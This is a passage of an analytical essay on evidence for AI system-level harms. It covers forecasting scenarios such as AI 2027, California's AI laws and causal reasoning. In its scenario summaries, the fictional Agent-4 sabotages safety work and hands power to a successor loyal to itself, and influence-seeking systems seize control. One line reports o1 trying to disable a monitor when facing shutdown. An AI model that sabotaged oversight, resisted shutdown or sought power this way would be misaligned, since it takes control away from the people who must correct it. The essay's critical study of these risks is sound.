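Testing the link through teams would mean studying organisations. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests deliberately sending human overseers examples that they ought to flag, roughly as Allegheny's software fault did by accident. An employer could also ask staff to write down their priorities for a set of cases, then have some decide with the AI and others without it. If the assisted decisions strayed further from the stated priorities, that would be direct evidence for the second step. Finding out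 whether such teams then drive out the rest would take years of records from competing firms.

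## Narrative scenarios: AI 2027 and the accumulation of small harms

Records from competing firms would take years to collect, and a government may have to decide sooner. Narrative scenarios don't require such records. Some give a date for every step, while others give only the order of events and are therefore harder to disprove.

### A race told month by month

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published the scenario AI 2027 in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can do AI research, to stay ahead of DeepCent and other American companies. By early 2026 its models have made algorithmic progress 50 per cent faster. That summer the Chinese government starts pooling the country's AI researchers and chips, and in February 2027 its spies steal OpenBrain's best model.

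In March 2027 OpenBrain builds a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but faster and more cheaply. The company runs 200,000 copies. Algorithmic progress rises to four times its normal speed, then to ten times by June and fifty times by September, when a model called Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human. But training mostly rewarded Agent-4 for succeeding at tasks and for seeming honest, so it treats the company's rules as an obstacle. The safety team finds signs that it is sabotaging the team's work. The evidence is circumstantial, and DeepCent is only two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

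In the "race" ending of AI 2027, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4, and the successor wins officials' trust by giving excellent advice. The United States and China build up AI-run weapons industries because they fear each other. In 2029 their AIs negotiate a peace that serves only the AIs, and in mid-2030 the resulting system kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the other ending, OpenBrain slows down and humans remain in control.

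Competition is the reason for almost every risky decision in the story. Without DeepCent, the committee would lose its main argument for carrying on. But Zwetsloot and Dafoe test whether a danger is structural by imagining one person acting differently. By that test, the danger here is only partly structural, because one changed vote would have tied the committee.

The near-term dates come from extrapolating trends. METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and about every four months after that. Later events are based more on judgement, informed by about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people. Kokotajlo and his co-authors considered their forecasts up to the end of 2026 much better grounded than the rest, and thought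 the leap they describe in 2027 could plausibly happen five times slower or faster. They chose 2027 as the single most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

### Decline without dates

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, wrote *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) partly to replace the picture of a single malicious AI surprising its makers. In the first half of the essay, machine learning makes society much better at reaching goals it can measure than goals it can't. For example, an agency may get better at reducing reported crime without preventing more crime. People at first notice such gaps and correct the measures, but the systems grow too complicated to correct, and human reasoning gradually loses influence over society's direction.

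In the second half, training happens to produce some systems that seek influence, because seeking influence helps them score well. They behave well as long as doing so benefits them. Then a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster makes some automated systems fail, the failures spread, and people find they can no longer run things without these systems.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes the role of small harms more explicit in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). She calls a risk "decisive" if one overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI, causes the catastrophe. She calls it "accumulative" if many smaller harms weaken society until it collapses from a shock it could once have survived.

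Her scenario begins with harms that already exist in milder forms. AI-made disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on facts. Connected devices give attackers more ways into essential systems. Governments and companies watch people more closely, which erodes trust and rights, while automation leaves many households less financially secure. Each problem makes the others harder to fix. For example, a government that few people trust will struggle to pass a security law or raise a tax. A cyberattack then cuts power over a wide area. Weakened institutions can't restore order, and unrest and conflict follow. The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe is similarly slow, but does not need a final shock.

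Some illustrative arithmetic shows how modest harms could add up to a large one. Suppose a society gets through a long blackout as long as at least one of five safeguards holds, such as emergency services or public trust in official advice. If each has a 10 per cent chance of failing, independently of the others, all five fail with probability

0.1⁵ = 0.001 per cent

If AI-related harms raise each chance to 40 per cent, the result is

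0.4⁵ ≈ 1 per cent

which is about a thousand times higher, though no single safeguard has become more likely to fail than to hold. In practice safeguards often fail together, so the initial risk would be higher and the increase smaller. Kasirzadeh can point to evidence for many of the separate harms. The evidence that they compound in this way is much thinner, and people also repair institutions after a scare.

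Neither Christiano nor Kasirzadeh says when each step should happen, so nobody can show that their scenarios are running late. Christiano's expectations have become much more specific since 2019. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Christiano recently predicted very rapid progress, with a potential takeover by AIs within 6 to 12 months, a claim people will be able to check.

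### The curve behind the date

AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* used two methods to estimate when a superhuman coder would arrive. One extended METR's trend, and the other predicted when AI would master a set of AI research tasks, then added time for the gaps between those tasks and the real job.

The main criticism concerned the shape of the trend. In one version of the model the trend accelerates, with each doubling of task length taking 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, then n doublings take

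4 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9) = 40 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

Going from 15-minute tasks to 256-hour tasks takes ten doublings, or 26 months, compared with 40 months at a steady rate. Twenty doublings take 35 months, and no number of doublings takes more than 40. If AI had started with tasks a thousand times shorter, lasting under a second, it would reach 256-hour tasks only nine months later. Critics objected that such a model's forecast depends on the assumed curve and hardly at all on what AI can do today. METR's data were also too sparse to distinguish this curve reliably from a steady one.

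The authors conceded several points. They corrected a graph that did not show a typical result of their model, and in July 2025 they made changes that pushed the median date back by 1.5 years. They still expected some acceleration, because an AI that could do everything people can do would have no limit on task length, and a steady trend would never reach that point. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, list disagreement over the curve among the "huge weaknesses" of relying on METR's trend. They now give more weight to how much AI speeds up programmers.

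*Comments on AI 2027* includes an objection to the second method, that forecasters tend to discover new gaps once AI has closed the old ones. It accepts the warning but replies that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from the real job. Some forecasters also chose overall dates later than the models' estimates. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* attributes one such delay, of about a year, to the chance that governments intervene or leading companies have setbacks.

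### How the dates have held up

Because AI 2027 dates its predictions, they can be checked against events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, compared 15 numerical predictions with what happened. It gave each one a "pace", which is 1 if progress was as fast as predicted and 0.5 if it was half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025. In the scenario, valuations reach $500 billion in June, but OpenAI reached that figure in October, taking six months instead of two, or about a third of the predicted pace.

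The prediction for OpenAI's revenue did better. Revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems, rose less than predicted. The scenario had them rising from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5 per cent.

The overall pace depends on how one averages the predictions. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, so the graders averaged within categories first and got 58 to 66 per cent of the forecast pace, which they summarised as about 65 per cent. Weighting all predictions equally gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. The graders' choice is defensible, since they cared more about what AI can do than about how many chips companies buy. The result also depends on which version of the forecast one grades. METR's measure was moving at 1.04 times the pace of a typical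 run of the original model in which a superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, but at 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken graph.

The graders converted the pace of 0.65 into new dates by, in effect, stretching the scenario's calendar. The scenario places the jump from automated coding to superintelligence in 2027, between 21 and 33 months after publication. Dividing those figures by 0.65 gives about 32 and 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

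In July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo revised the figure to about 75 per cent in a note added to the post. In their August update, Lifland and colleagues put it at 70 to 90 per cent. But by then they had removed some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so the rise from 65 per cent doesn't reflect acceleration alone.

The forecasters' dates have moved in both directions. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), published in April, moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project published another update, headlined "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The technology writer Ramez Naam disagrees in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that benchmarks favour tidy tasks and that OpenAI's data on its internal work show AI handling much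 shorter tasks than AI 2027 projected. He also finds that the length of the tasks AI handled at an 80 per cent success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than the scenario implies. His evidence is closer to real work than a benchmark is, though it covers only a few months.

None of these numbers measures the accuracy of the predictions about harm. The 2025 predictions were mostly about capabilities, computing power and money, and the steps that lead to disaster only begin in 2027. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* made a similar point, that people can already check predictions about benchmark scores, but nobody can grade a claim about whether a model is aligned until something goes badly wrong. Revenue that matches the forecast would be some evidence that the writers understand the industry, but almost no evidence that Agent-4 would deceive its makers or that a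 committee would vote to keep it.

The few predictions about institutions that were checked proved less accurate. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* lists public concern about AI as the biggest error, since the survey used to measure it had shown no increase. It also finds no sign that China had merged its AI projects by mid-2026, although the prediction that China would lag by about six months looked roughly right. The first grading had estimated the leading American company's advantage over its domestic rivals at zero to two months, whereas the scenario had predicted three to nine. A closer race could increase the pressure on each company, but it differs from the race in the scenario, where OpenBrain could choose to use its lead over American rivals to work on safety.

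### Why detail persuades

Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and each is 90 per cent likely if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole sequence is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35 per cent

The scenario as written will probably not happen, even though each step is likely. If ten steps are each 80 per cent likely given the ones before, the chance that all ten happen is about 11 per cent.

People often judge a scenario more likely when it includes more detail. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman describe questioning professional forecasters in 1982 about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that such a break would also occur. The second event cannot be more likely than the first,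 because it is one of the ways the first could happen. But the second group's average estimate was 0.47 per cent, compared with 0.14 per cent for the first group. The invasion made the break easier to believe by supplying a cause.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised AI forecasts, makes the same point about AI 2027 in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. He sees only a very small probability that events will go exactly as described. He is right, but this is true of every detailed scenario, including useful ones. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on the AXRP podcast, Lifland acknowledges that vague claims are more likely to be true, but says that working through a specific case is valuable even if that case is unlikely.

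The better defence is that a scenario can stand for a class of outcomes. If ten routes lead to people losing control and each has a 3 per cent chance, with no overlap, the story of any one route is 97 per cent likely to be wrong, but the outcome has a 30 per cent chance. This defence works only if someone has looked for the other routes. AI 2027 does this for one important step, in which AI systems start to reason in a form that people can't read. It suggests two substitutes for that form, an artificial language or English reasoning with hidden messages. It also says that if AIs still reason in mostly honest English when they automate AI research, the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". Doubts about steps like this matter much more than doubts about whether the theft happens in February.

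Multiplying probabilities lowers the likelihood of Kasirzadeh's scenario less because none of its early harms is essential. If five harms each have an independent 70 per cent chance of becoming serious, there is only a 17 per cent chance that all five will, but an 84 per cent chance that at least three will. The scenario's overall likelihood also depends on the probability that serious harms lead to collapse, which is the hardest to estimate.

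### What scenario exercises do for judgement

Writing a scenario forces its authors to make assumptions that others can attack. Critics could find the faults in AI 2027's model because the authors had published it. A scenario also suggests what to watch, such as the leading company's annualised revenue and valuation, which AI 2027 has reaching $55 billion and $2.5 trillion in 2026. Scenarios also let people rehearse a decision before they face it. Company directors who have read about the 6–4 vote could settle in advance what evidence would make them stop using a model.

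Research is mixed on whether such exercises make people better forecasters. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock had experts work through scenarios for countries such as Canada. Many then gave too much probability to too many scenarios, so their estimates for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100 per cent. The open-minded experts, who were otherwise the better forecasters, were especially prone to this. Reading AI 2027 may therefore make someone more aware of possibilities but worse at judging how likely they are.

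Acting out a situation seems to help more. In experiments on real but disguised conflicts, Kesten Green (2005) found that groups who played the parties predicted the decision correctly about 60 per cent of the time, roughly twice the rate of people who only read the description. This is encouraging for tabletop exercises about how officials would respond to a warning, but much less so for the later parts of AI 2027, in which someone has to play a superintelligence. Kokotajlo and his co-authors compare that task to predicting the chess moves of a much better player.

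AI 2027 also cites the track record of one of its authors, who wrote a scenario in August 2021 that correctly predicted American export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. He got many other things wrong, and one fairly successful scenario can't show how well the method works, particularly when its author is one of the people judging it. A fair test would collect scenarios at publication and grade them all later, including the forgotten ones.

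### Putting dates on an accumulation of harms

Kasirzadeh's scenario could be made gradable too. The dates and thresholds below are only illustrations, and a real version would need a named data source for each row.

| Step | Dated version | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | By 2028, people in a yearly test tell real news clips from AI-made ones no better than chance | Accuracy holds steady |
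| Surveillance and lost trust | By 2029, trust in government falls further where police adopt AI surveillance than in similar places | Trust falls equally in both |
| Insecure systems | By 2030, cyberattacks cause twice as many power cuts as in 2026 | Attacks increase but power cuts don't |
| Economic strain | By 2030, more households in AI-exposed jobs are unable to pay an unexpected bill, compared with other households | The two groups change alike |
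| Weaker response to shocks | By 2032, places with more of these harms take longer to recover from a major power cut | Recovery time is unrelated to the harms |

The first four rows could all come true without confirming her hypothesis, because each describes a separate harm. Only the last row tests whether the harms compound. Researchers don't need to wait for a catastrophe or an AI-assisted attack to run that test, since storms cause power outages every year. They would have to compare each place with its own earlier recoveries from storms of similar strength, because poor areas may suffer more of the harms and also have older power lines. If the places where trust and household finances had worsened most recovered as quickly as before, the accumulation hypothesis would be much weaker.

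## California's frontier AI laws: how much evidence a government should require

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill. It would have required developers who spent more than $100 million training a model to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and report incidents. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties. No AI model had caused harm on that scale, and much of the dispute over the bill was about whether a government should act before one did.

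### Waiting for evidence

Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California had opposed the bill in an open letter to Newsom. They wrote that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties or creating weapons. Newsom accepted in his veto message that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". He also objected that the bill singled out models by their cost without considering whether anyone used them in high-risk settings.

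Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers took a more qualified position in a 2024 article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They argued that policymakers should require strong evidence of a risk before adopting "highly committal" policy. A licensing scheme would be an example, because it is expensive and hard to undo once companies have reorganised around it. They also called for research on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines.

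*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes all three documents and argues in response that existing evidence is not a fair sample of the dangers. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for instance, never published a report on the decisions that led to Bing's "Sydney" personality. Researchers also tend to study what they can easily measure. They can train a model not to make openly prejudiced statements, for example, but subtler prejudiced associations persist and are harder to detect.

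There is no past record of an unprecedented harm. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth in 1986. Those nine successes were limited evidence of safety, because a vehicle with a 28 per cent chance of failing on each flight would still complete nine in a row about 5 per cent of the time.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they go about it. For food, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule, and requiring nutrition labels is a process rule. They argue that weak evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule but is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because process rules produce evidence. They list 15 aims for such rules, including registration of large models, independent risk assessments and incident reports. By their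 count, the only aim the US federal government had fully achieved by February 2025 was a national institute to study AI risks.

Companies have a reason not to document dangers unless the law requires it. Casper and colleagues quote a legal website's advice that an engineer's email about a possible design fault may later help someone sue the company.

This answers Lofgren's letter well but the 2024 article less well, because the article reserves its high standard of evidence for highly committal policy. Casper and colleagues accept something close to that when they allow weak evidence to delay substantive rules. SB 1047 contained both reporting requirements and substantive rules, so people who agreed about reporting could still disagree about the bill. Casper and colleagues also complain that five of the article's seventeen authors had industry ties it did not disclose. The article should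 have disclosed those ties, but they don't make its argument wrong.

The case for process rules has weaknesses too. Casper and colleagues call the risk of imposing unintended paperwork "practically negligible". That may be true of registering a model, but much less so of a dozen duties together, especially for a small company. Process rules can also produce false reassurance, as the Ombudsman's report on Robodebt did. Gaps in the evidence are a reason to look harder for a danger, but they don't show that it exists.

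### A wider definition of evidence

In the month of the veto, Newsom asked three experts to advise California on guardrails for AI. The result was *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Several of its contributors, including Bommasani, a lead writer, had also co-written the 2024 article.

The report discusses what the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* calls the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on limited evidence may adopt ineffective or unnecessary rules, but if they wait for stronger evidence, a sudden advance in AI may leave society unprepared or make it too late to prevent harm.

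Bommasani and colleagues respond by widening what counts as evidence. They say policymakers should consider not only observed harm but also historical cases, models, simulations and adversarial tests, in which researchers try to make a system misbehave. They point out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive harm.

The history of tobacco illustrates what happens when an industry controls the evidence. Studies in the 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer. The companies' own research confirmed the danger, but they publicly emphasised uncertainty and supported research organisations that called for more studies. The first warning required on American cigarette packets, in 1966, said only that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Bommasani and colleagues conclude that companies should disclose what they know about risks and that independent experts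 should verify it.

They use energy policy to argue for modelling. Exxon's researchers projected global warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. The British government later commissioned the Stern Review, which used economic models to compare the costs of action and delay. It estimated that unchecked climate change could cost 5 per cent of GDP a year, and perhaps as much as 20 per cent, whereas cutting emissions would cost about 1 per cent.

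The comparison with climate change may overstate how dependable modelling is for AI. Climate models use well-established physics, and researchers can check them against measured temperatures. The central assumption of Korinek and Suh's wage model has no such check. Even the Stern Review's totals were controversial, because they depended on how much weight it gave to losses in the distant future.

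Another problem is that Bommasani and colleagues include no case in which a government acted on a warning that proved false. The early warnings about tobacco and climate change were right, and the other three examples (pesticides, building codes and seat belts) are of successful regulation. These cases can therefore illustrate the harm that delay can do, but they can't be used to estimate how often early warnings prove right.

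They also argue that policymakers need to simulate the use of AI at scale to see how individual decisions add up to a systemic risk. Evidence of system-level harm requires such simulations, but their examples from AI are tests of individual models. In one, OpenAI's o1 tried to disable a monitoring mechanism 5 per cent of the time after researchers indicated that it would be shut down. The report also excludes AI's effects on labour, although it lists labour-market disruption among the risks of widespread use. Governments' employment data are already some of the best available on a possible system-level harm.

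Once models and simulations count as evidence, someone has to decide which ones are good enough. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) defines rigorous evidence as information from methods that are transparent, replicable and sound. Anthropic's study of Claude conversations falls short of that definition because outsiders can't obtain the transcripts. An economic model with published equations would be transparent and replicable even if its main assumption were wrong.

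Bommasani also finds that AI policy has no established process for reaching scientific consensus. He proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, learn from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. When that panel's authors cannot agree, they describe the uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical likelihoods. If AI researchers did the same, a legislator could at least tell whether experts consider a model's forecast likely or merely possible.

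### What California now requires companies to report

SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, kept mainly the parts of SB 1047 that produce information. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* explains that certain developers of advanced models must publish their safety frameworks, report specified critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. But the law as passed defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. A feedback loop in policing would not qualify, nor would a slow decline in hiring, however large the total loss.

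Two laws signed on 9 September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, regulate AI auditors. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), auditors must register with the state from 2029, cannot evaluate their own earlier work, and must keep their reports for at least ten years. Companies do not have to commission an audit, but having one may reduce their legal liability. Nine days after the signing, Governor Newsom ordered officials to bring some deadlines forward by about a year and convened experts to recommend stronger safety laws. La Nación's *Oficial y confirmado* quotes Jerry McNerney, the senator behind SB 813, as saying that the bill puts into law a main recommendation of the governor's expert committee.

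SB 813, as reproduced by GovBuddy, defines a covered audit as one that assesses controls "necessary for compliance with state law". The definition in an earlier version also included assessments against an "advanced safety standard", according to a California Assembly committee's analysis. An auditor who checks only compliance has no reason to look for a system-level harm unless a law already addresses it.

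SB 951, a law on layoffs that Newsom signed on 30 September, should produce more direct evidence. National Law Review's *California Amends Cal/WARN Act to Require AI and Automation Disclosures* (2026) sets out its terms. From January 2027, an employer that must give notice of a mass layoff must also state whether AI or other automation caused it "in whole or in substantial part". The notice must give the number and type of jobs affected, the work to be automated and the kind of technology. The state will publish quarterly summaries, and by January 2028 it must report to the legislature on how AI affects hiring.

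Layoff notices would not show the drop in hiring that the payroll research found. SB 951 also requires employers to report certain cases in which they stop hiring because technology has reduced their need for staff, according to National Law Review's *California Signs Landmark New AI Workplace Laws on Termination, Layoffs and Surveillance* (2026). Those reports could be more informative than the notices if employers know and admit why they left posts empty.

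National Law Review's *New California Laws Regulate Employers’ Use of AI in the Workplace* (2026) points out that the law gives no guidance on when automation has caused a layoff "in substantial part". A company may avoid the label to protect its reputation, or blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway. The layoff rules apply only to sites that have employed at least 75 people in the past year, and generally to layoffs of 50 or more. The quarterly totals will therefore be a poor measure of how many jobs AI has eliminated, and they won't count jobs it has created.

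The individual notices may be more useful than the totals. They would identify the employer, the technology and the automated tasks, which is part of the record of AI adoption that Lambert and Schindler lacked. Researchers could link the notices to payroll data and compare these employers with similar ones that had not automated the same work.

Other new laws produce evidence closer to individual decisions. Under SB 947, an employer that relies mainly on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker must have a person corroborate the result and notify the worker. The notices go to individual workers, so someone would have to collect many to find a pattern. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that SB 1119 requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots. If auditors can examine real conversations, they could provide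 the outside check that the Claude study lacked, at least for children.

### The evidence that reaches regulators

Governments also receive evidence from responses to consultations. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, analysed 2,664 comments on 40 federal consultations related to AI. In a comment of typical length, a business cited about four sources, while a university or civil society group cited more than nine. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which relied mostly on websites.

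These results count against the fear that companies use public comments to overwhelm regulators with technical evidence. Tran and colleagues also say that the low citation rate conflicts with industry's calls for evidence-based policy. That claim is less certain, because they did not examine the purpose of each citation, and a source classed as a "website" could be a detailed technical report. The study also doesn't cover lobbying or show whether comments changed any rule.

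Some commenters relied heavily on their own work. Thirty-eight of them, including universities and civil society groups as well as companies, accounted for 55 per cent of all citations to a commenter's own organisation. About 42 per cent of research citations were to preprints, papers that had not yet passed peer review. Regulators can learn of new findings sooner from preprints, but they have to judge the quality themselves. Of the 921 different preprints cited, 401 later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue.

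Tran and colleagues excluded attachments shorter than two pages and near-identical letters. In one of the letters, an animation artist said that AI companies had used people's work without consent and were now competing for the same clients. Excluding such letters makes sense in a study of citations, but a regulator who did the same would lose the kind of testimony that helped explain how Robodebt harmed people.

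### A standard that varies with the decision

The probability that justifies a rule depends on what the rule costs and how much harm it would prevent. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that AI will cause a $10 billion loss, and a rule would prevent a quarter of it. The rule is then worth up to

0.01 × 0.25 × $10 billion = $25 million

A reporting duty that costs $5 million passes this test. A licensing scheme that costs $200 million does not, unless the probability of the loss is at least

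$200 million / (0.25 × $10 billion) = 8 per cent

The same evidence can therefore be strong enough for one part of a bill and too weak for another.

A reporting duty may not prevent a quarter of the loss by itself, however. Much of its value comes from telling the government whether it needs a stronger rule. Suppose the 1 per cent figure reflects uncertainty about whether the danger is real. There is a 5 per cent chance that it is, in which case the loss has a 20 per cent chance of happening, and a 95 per cent chance that there is no danger at all. If reports reveal a real danger, licensing will prevent an expected loss of $500 million at a cost of $200 million. The value of finding out is

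0.05 × ($500 million − $200 million) = $15 million

or three times the cost of the reports. They would break even if they detected a real danger one time in three and never raised a false alarm. This supports Casper and colleagues' case for seeking evidence first, but only if the government is prepared to act on what it learns. If it would reject licensing whatever the reports said, their value for that decision is zero.

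Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would reject the probabilities in these calculations. Their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024), which Casper and colleagues quote, says that estimating the probability of a disaster from AGI is "not meaningful" because there are no past data to calibrate predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that policymakers should not act on such speculative estimates.

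They are right that nobody can check a figure like 1 per cent for an event without precedent. The size of the loss may be just as uncertain. If it were $100 billion, the licensing scheme would pass the test at a probability of only 0.8 per cent, and if it were human extinction, almost any probability would be enough. Any rule can pass once someone names a large enough disaster, so the test is not much use for judging rules meant to prevent extreme disasters.

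Given the other figures, a legislature that rejects the licensing scheme because of its cost is acting as if the probability were below 8 per cent, even if it declines to estimate one. Calculating the break-even point shows what its members would have to believe to justify that decision, even if they can't agree on a forecast.

A government can make some decisions without knowing the probability of a future disaster. There is already clear evidence of harm from scams and privacy violations, and those harms might justify the cost of an incident-reporting system that could cover them. If two rules would prevent the same losses, a government can choose the cheaper one however likely those losses are. Other rules protect a right, such as California's current ban on most employers' use of AI surveillance to infer a worker's emotions, which applies even if the employer never uses the result in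 a decision.

Legislators can also decide in advance what evidence would lead them to adopt a stronger rule. Before the hiring report arrives in January 2028, California's legislature could specify how much junior hiring would have to fall at firms that automate, compared with similar firms that don't, for it to consider more than a disclosure requirement. Supporters and opponents of regulation would have to agree on a test before either side knew the result.

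## What the cases share, where they differ, and how to combine the evidence

A legislature that wants to agree on a test in advance needs to know what each kind of evidence can settle. The table below shows what each case contributes to the five kinds of claim about system-level harm. "Established" means the finding would survive most reasonable objections. "Suggested" means the evidence favors one conclusion but leaves a serious rival explanation or depends on untested assumptions. "Untouched" means nobody had evidence on the point. California's laws have no row because they deal with how much evidence to require, not with whether a harm occurred.

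| Case and suspected harm | It exists | How common it is | How it comes about | What caused it in a given instance | What will happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive policing: repeated over-policing of the same areas | Suggested | Suggested | Suggested | Tested once, no difference found | Untouched |
| Robodebt: false debts | Established | Suggested | Established | Established | Untouched |
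| Allegheny tool: extra scrutiny of families who use public services | Suggested | Untouched | Suggested | Suggested | Untouched |
| Pricing software: higher prices without an agreement | Suggested | Untouched | Suggested | Suggested | Untouched |
| AI and jobs: fewer openings for young workers | Suggested | Suggested | Suggested | Suggested | Suggested |
| Gradual disempowerment: people lose influence over institutions | Untouched | Untouched | Suggested | Untouched | Suggested |
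| Claude conversations: people give up their own judgement | Suggested | Suggested | Suggested | Untouched | Untouched |
| AI 2027 and similar scenarios: loss of control or collapse | Untouched | Untouched | Suggested | Untouched | Suggested |

Across the cases, access to records mattered at least as much as the choice of method. Robodebt is the only case in the table with an established finding. Its investigators had no better method than the others, but they had the legal power to obtain internal memos, and anyone could redo the arithmetic behind a debt. The case of the German petrol stations comes closest, because the law requires stations to disclose their prices, but no public record showed which stations used the software.

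No row in the table is marked "established" for how common the harm is. Researchers did not choose Robodebt or Allegheny at random, so neither case shows what happens in a typical agency. The Claude study did sample conversations at random, but a person checked too few of the ratings for its rates to be reliable.

Most of the forecasts come from work that has not observed the harm. The gradual disempowerment argument and AI 2027 have entries only for how the harm would come about and what will happen. Research on employment has both records and forecasts, but the records do not test the assumption behind the most drastic forecasts. Every row has evidence on how the harm comes about. A field study and a model can both describe the same steps, so the mechanism is the natural place to connect them.

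### A correlation and a mechanism

A plausible mechanism may not have caused anything. In 2007 the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed that a causal claim in medicine needs two kinds of support. As Williamson (2019) restates the thesis in *Establishing causal claims in medicine*, researchers normally have to establish both that the supposed cause and effect are correlated and that some underlying mechanism can account for the correlation. Shan and Williamson (2023) call the thesis Evidential Pluralism and extend it beyond medicine in *Evidential Pluralism in the Social Sciences*.

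Evidence of correlation and evidence of mechanism each make up for a weakness in the other. Two things can rise together by chance, or because a third drives both. A mechanism can be real but weak, or a second mechanism can cancel it. For example, AI may write code that trainees used to write, while cheaper software brings in enough new projects to keep the trainees employed. Shan and Williamson therefore ask for a correlation that persists after researchers allow for likely confounders, and for mechanisms whose combined effect is large enough to explain it. If AI had taken over only 5 per cent of the work in exposed junior jobs, that alone would be unlikely to explain a 19 per cent gap in employment.

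One of their examples is Jeremy Weinstein's research on civil wars. Weinstein argued that the resources available to a rebel group shape who joins it, which affects how the group organises itself and uses violence. He used newspaper data on attacks in Mozambique, Peru and Uganda to show the correlation, and interviews and local histories as evidence of what happened inside the groups.

The philosopher Julian Reiss objects that a researcher can have evidence of both a correlation and a mechanism and still be wrong about causation. Suppose people who watch violent television are more violent, and some viewers become more aggressive by identifying with the characters. Watching might make other viewers less violent by the same amount, and social class might explain the correlation. Shan and Williamson reply that their thesis already requires researchers to check for confounders and opposing mechanisms.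 This answers Reiss, but it makes the standard much harder to meet, especially for a new technology whose opposing effects nobody has had time to discover.

A different objection is that researchers can sometimes do without the correlation. *The Russo-Williamson Theses in the social sciences* (Claveau, 2012) uses the example of unemployment benefits. Economists broadly agreed that stricter conditions for receiving benefits lower a country's unemployment rate, although they had no measure of strictness that worked across countries. They relied instead on models and on evidence of how individuals behave. Shan and Williamson answer that correlations did exist within single countries, such as one in Switzerland between warnings of benefit cuts and people leaving unemployment. They doubt that anyone had established the claim for countries in general.

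That reply works partly by raising the standard for calling a claim "established", and some well-accepted claims might not meet it. By 1962, Britain's Royal College of Physicians had concluded, mainly from statistical studies, that cigarettes cause lung cancer, though biologists were still working out how. In *Mechanistic evidence*, Illari (2011) finds the thesis ambiguous, for example about how much evidence of a mechanism it requires, and defends two weaker versions but not the stronger ones.

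A weaker version of the thesis suits system-level harm. Recalculating one Robodebt recipient's debt from their real fortnightly income showed what would have happened without averaging, so nobody needed a correlation across thousands of people to know why that debt was false. For most other harms, nobody can calculate the counterfactual, and relying on either half of the evidence alone leaves an obvious way to be wrong. The thesis also does not require researchers to identify the exact mechanism. The German study, for instance, suggests that pricing software weakened competition but does not show how. A regulator would still want to know, because learned punishment and a price-matching rule need different remedies.

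### Clues from inside a single case

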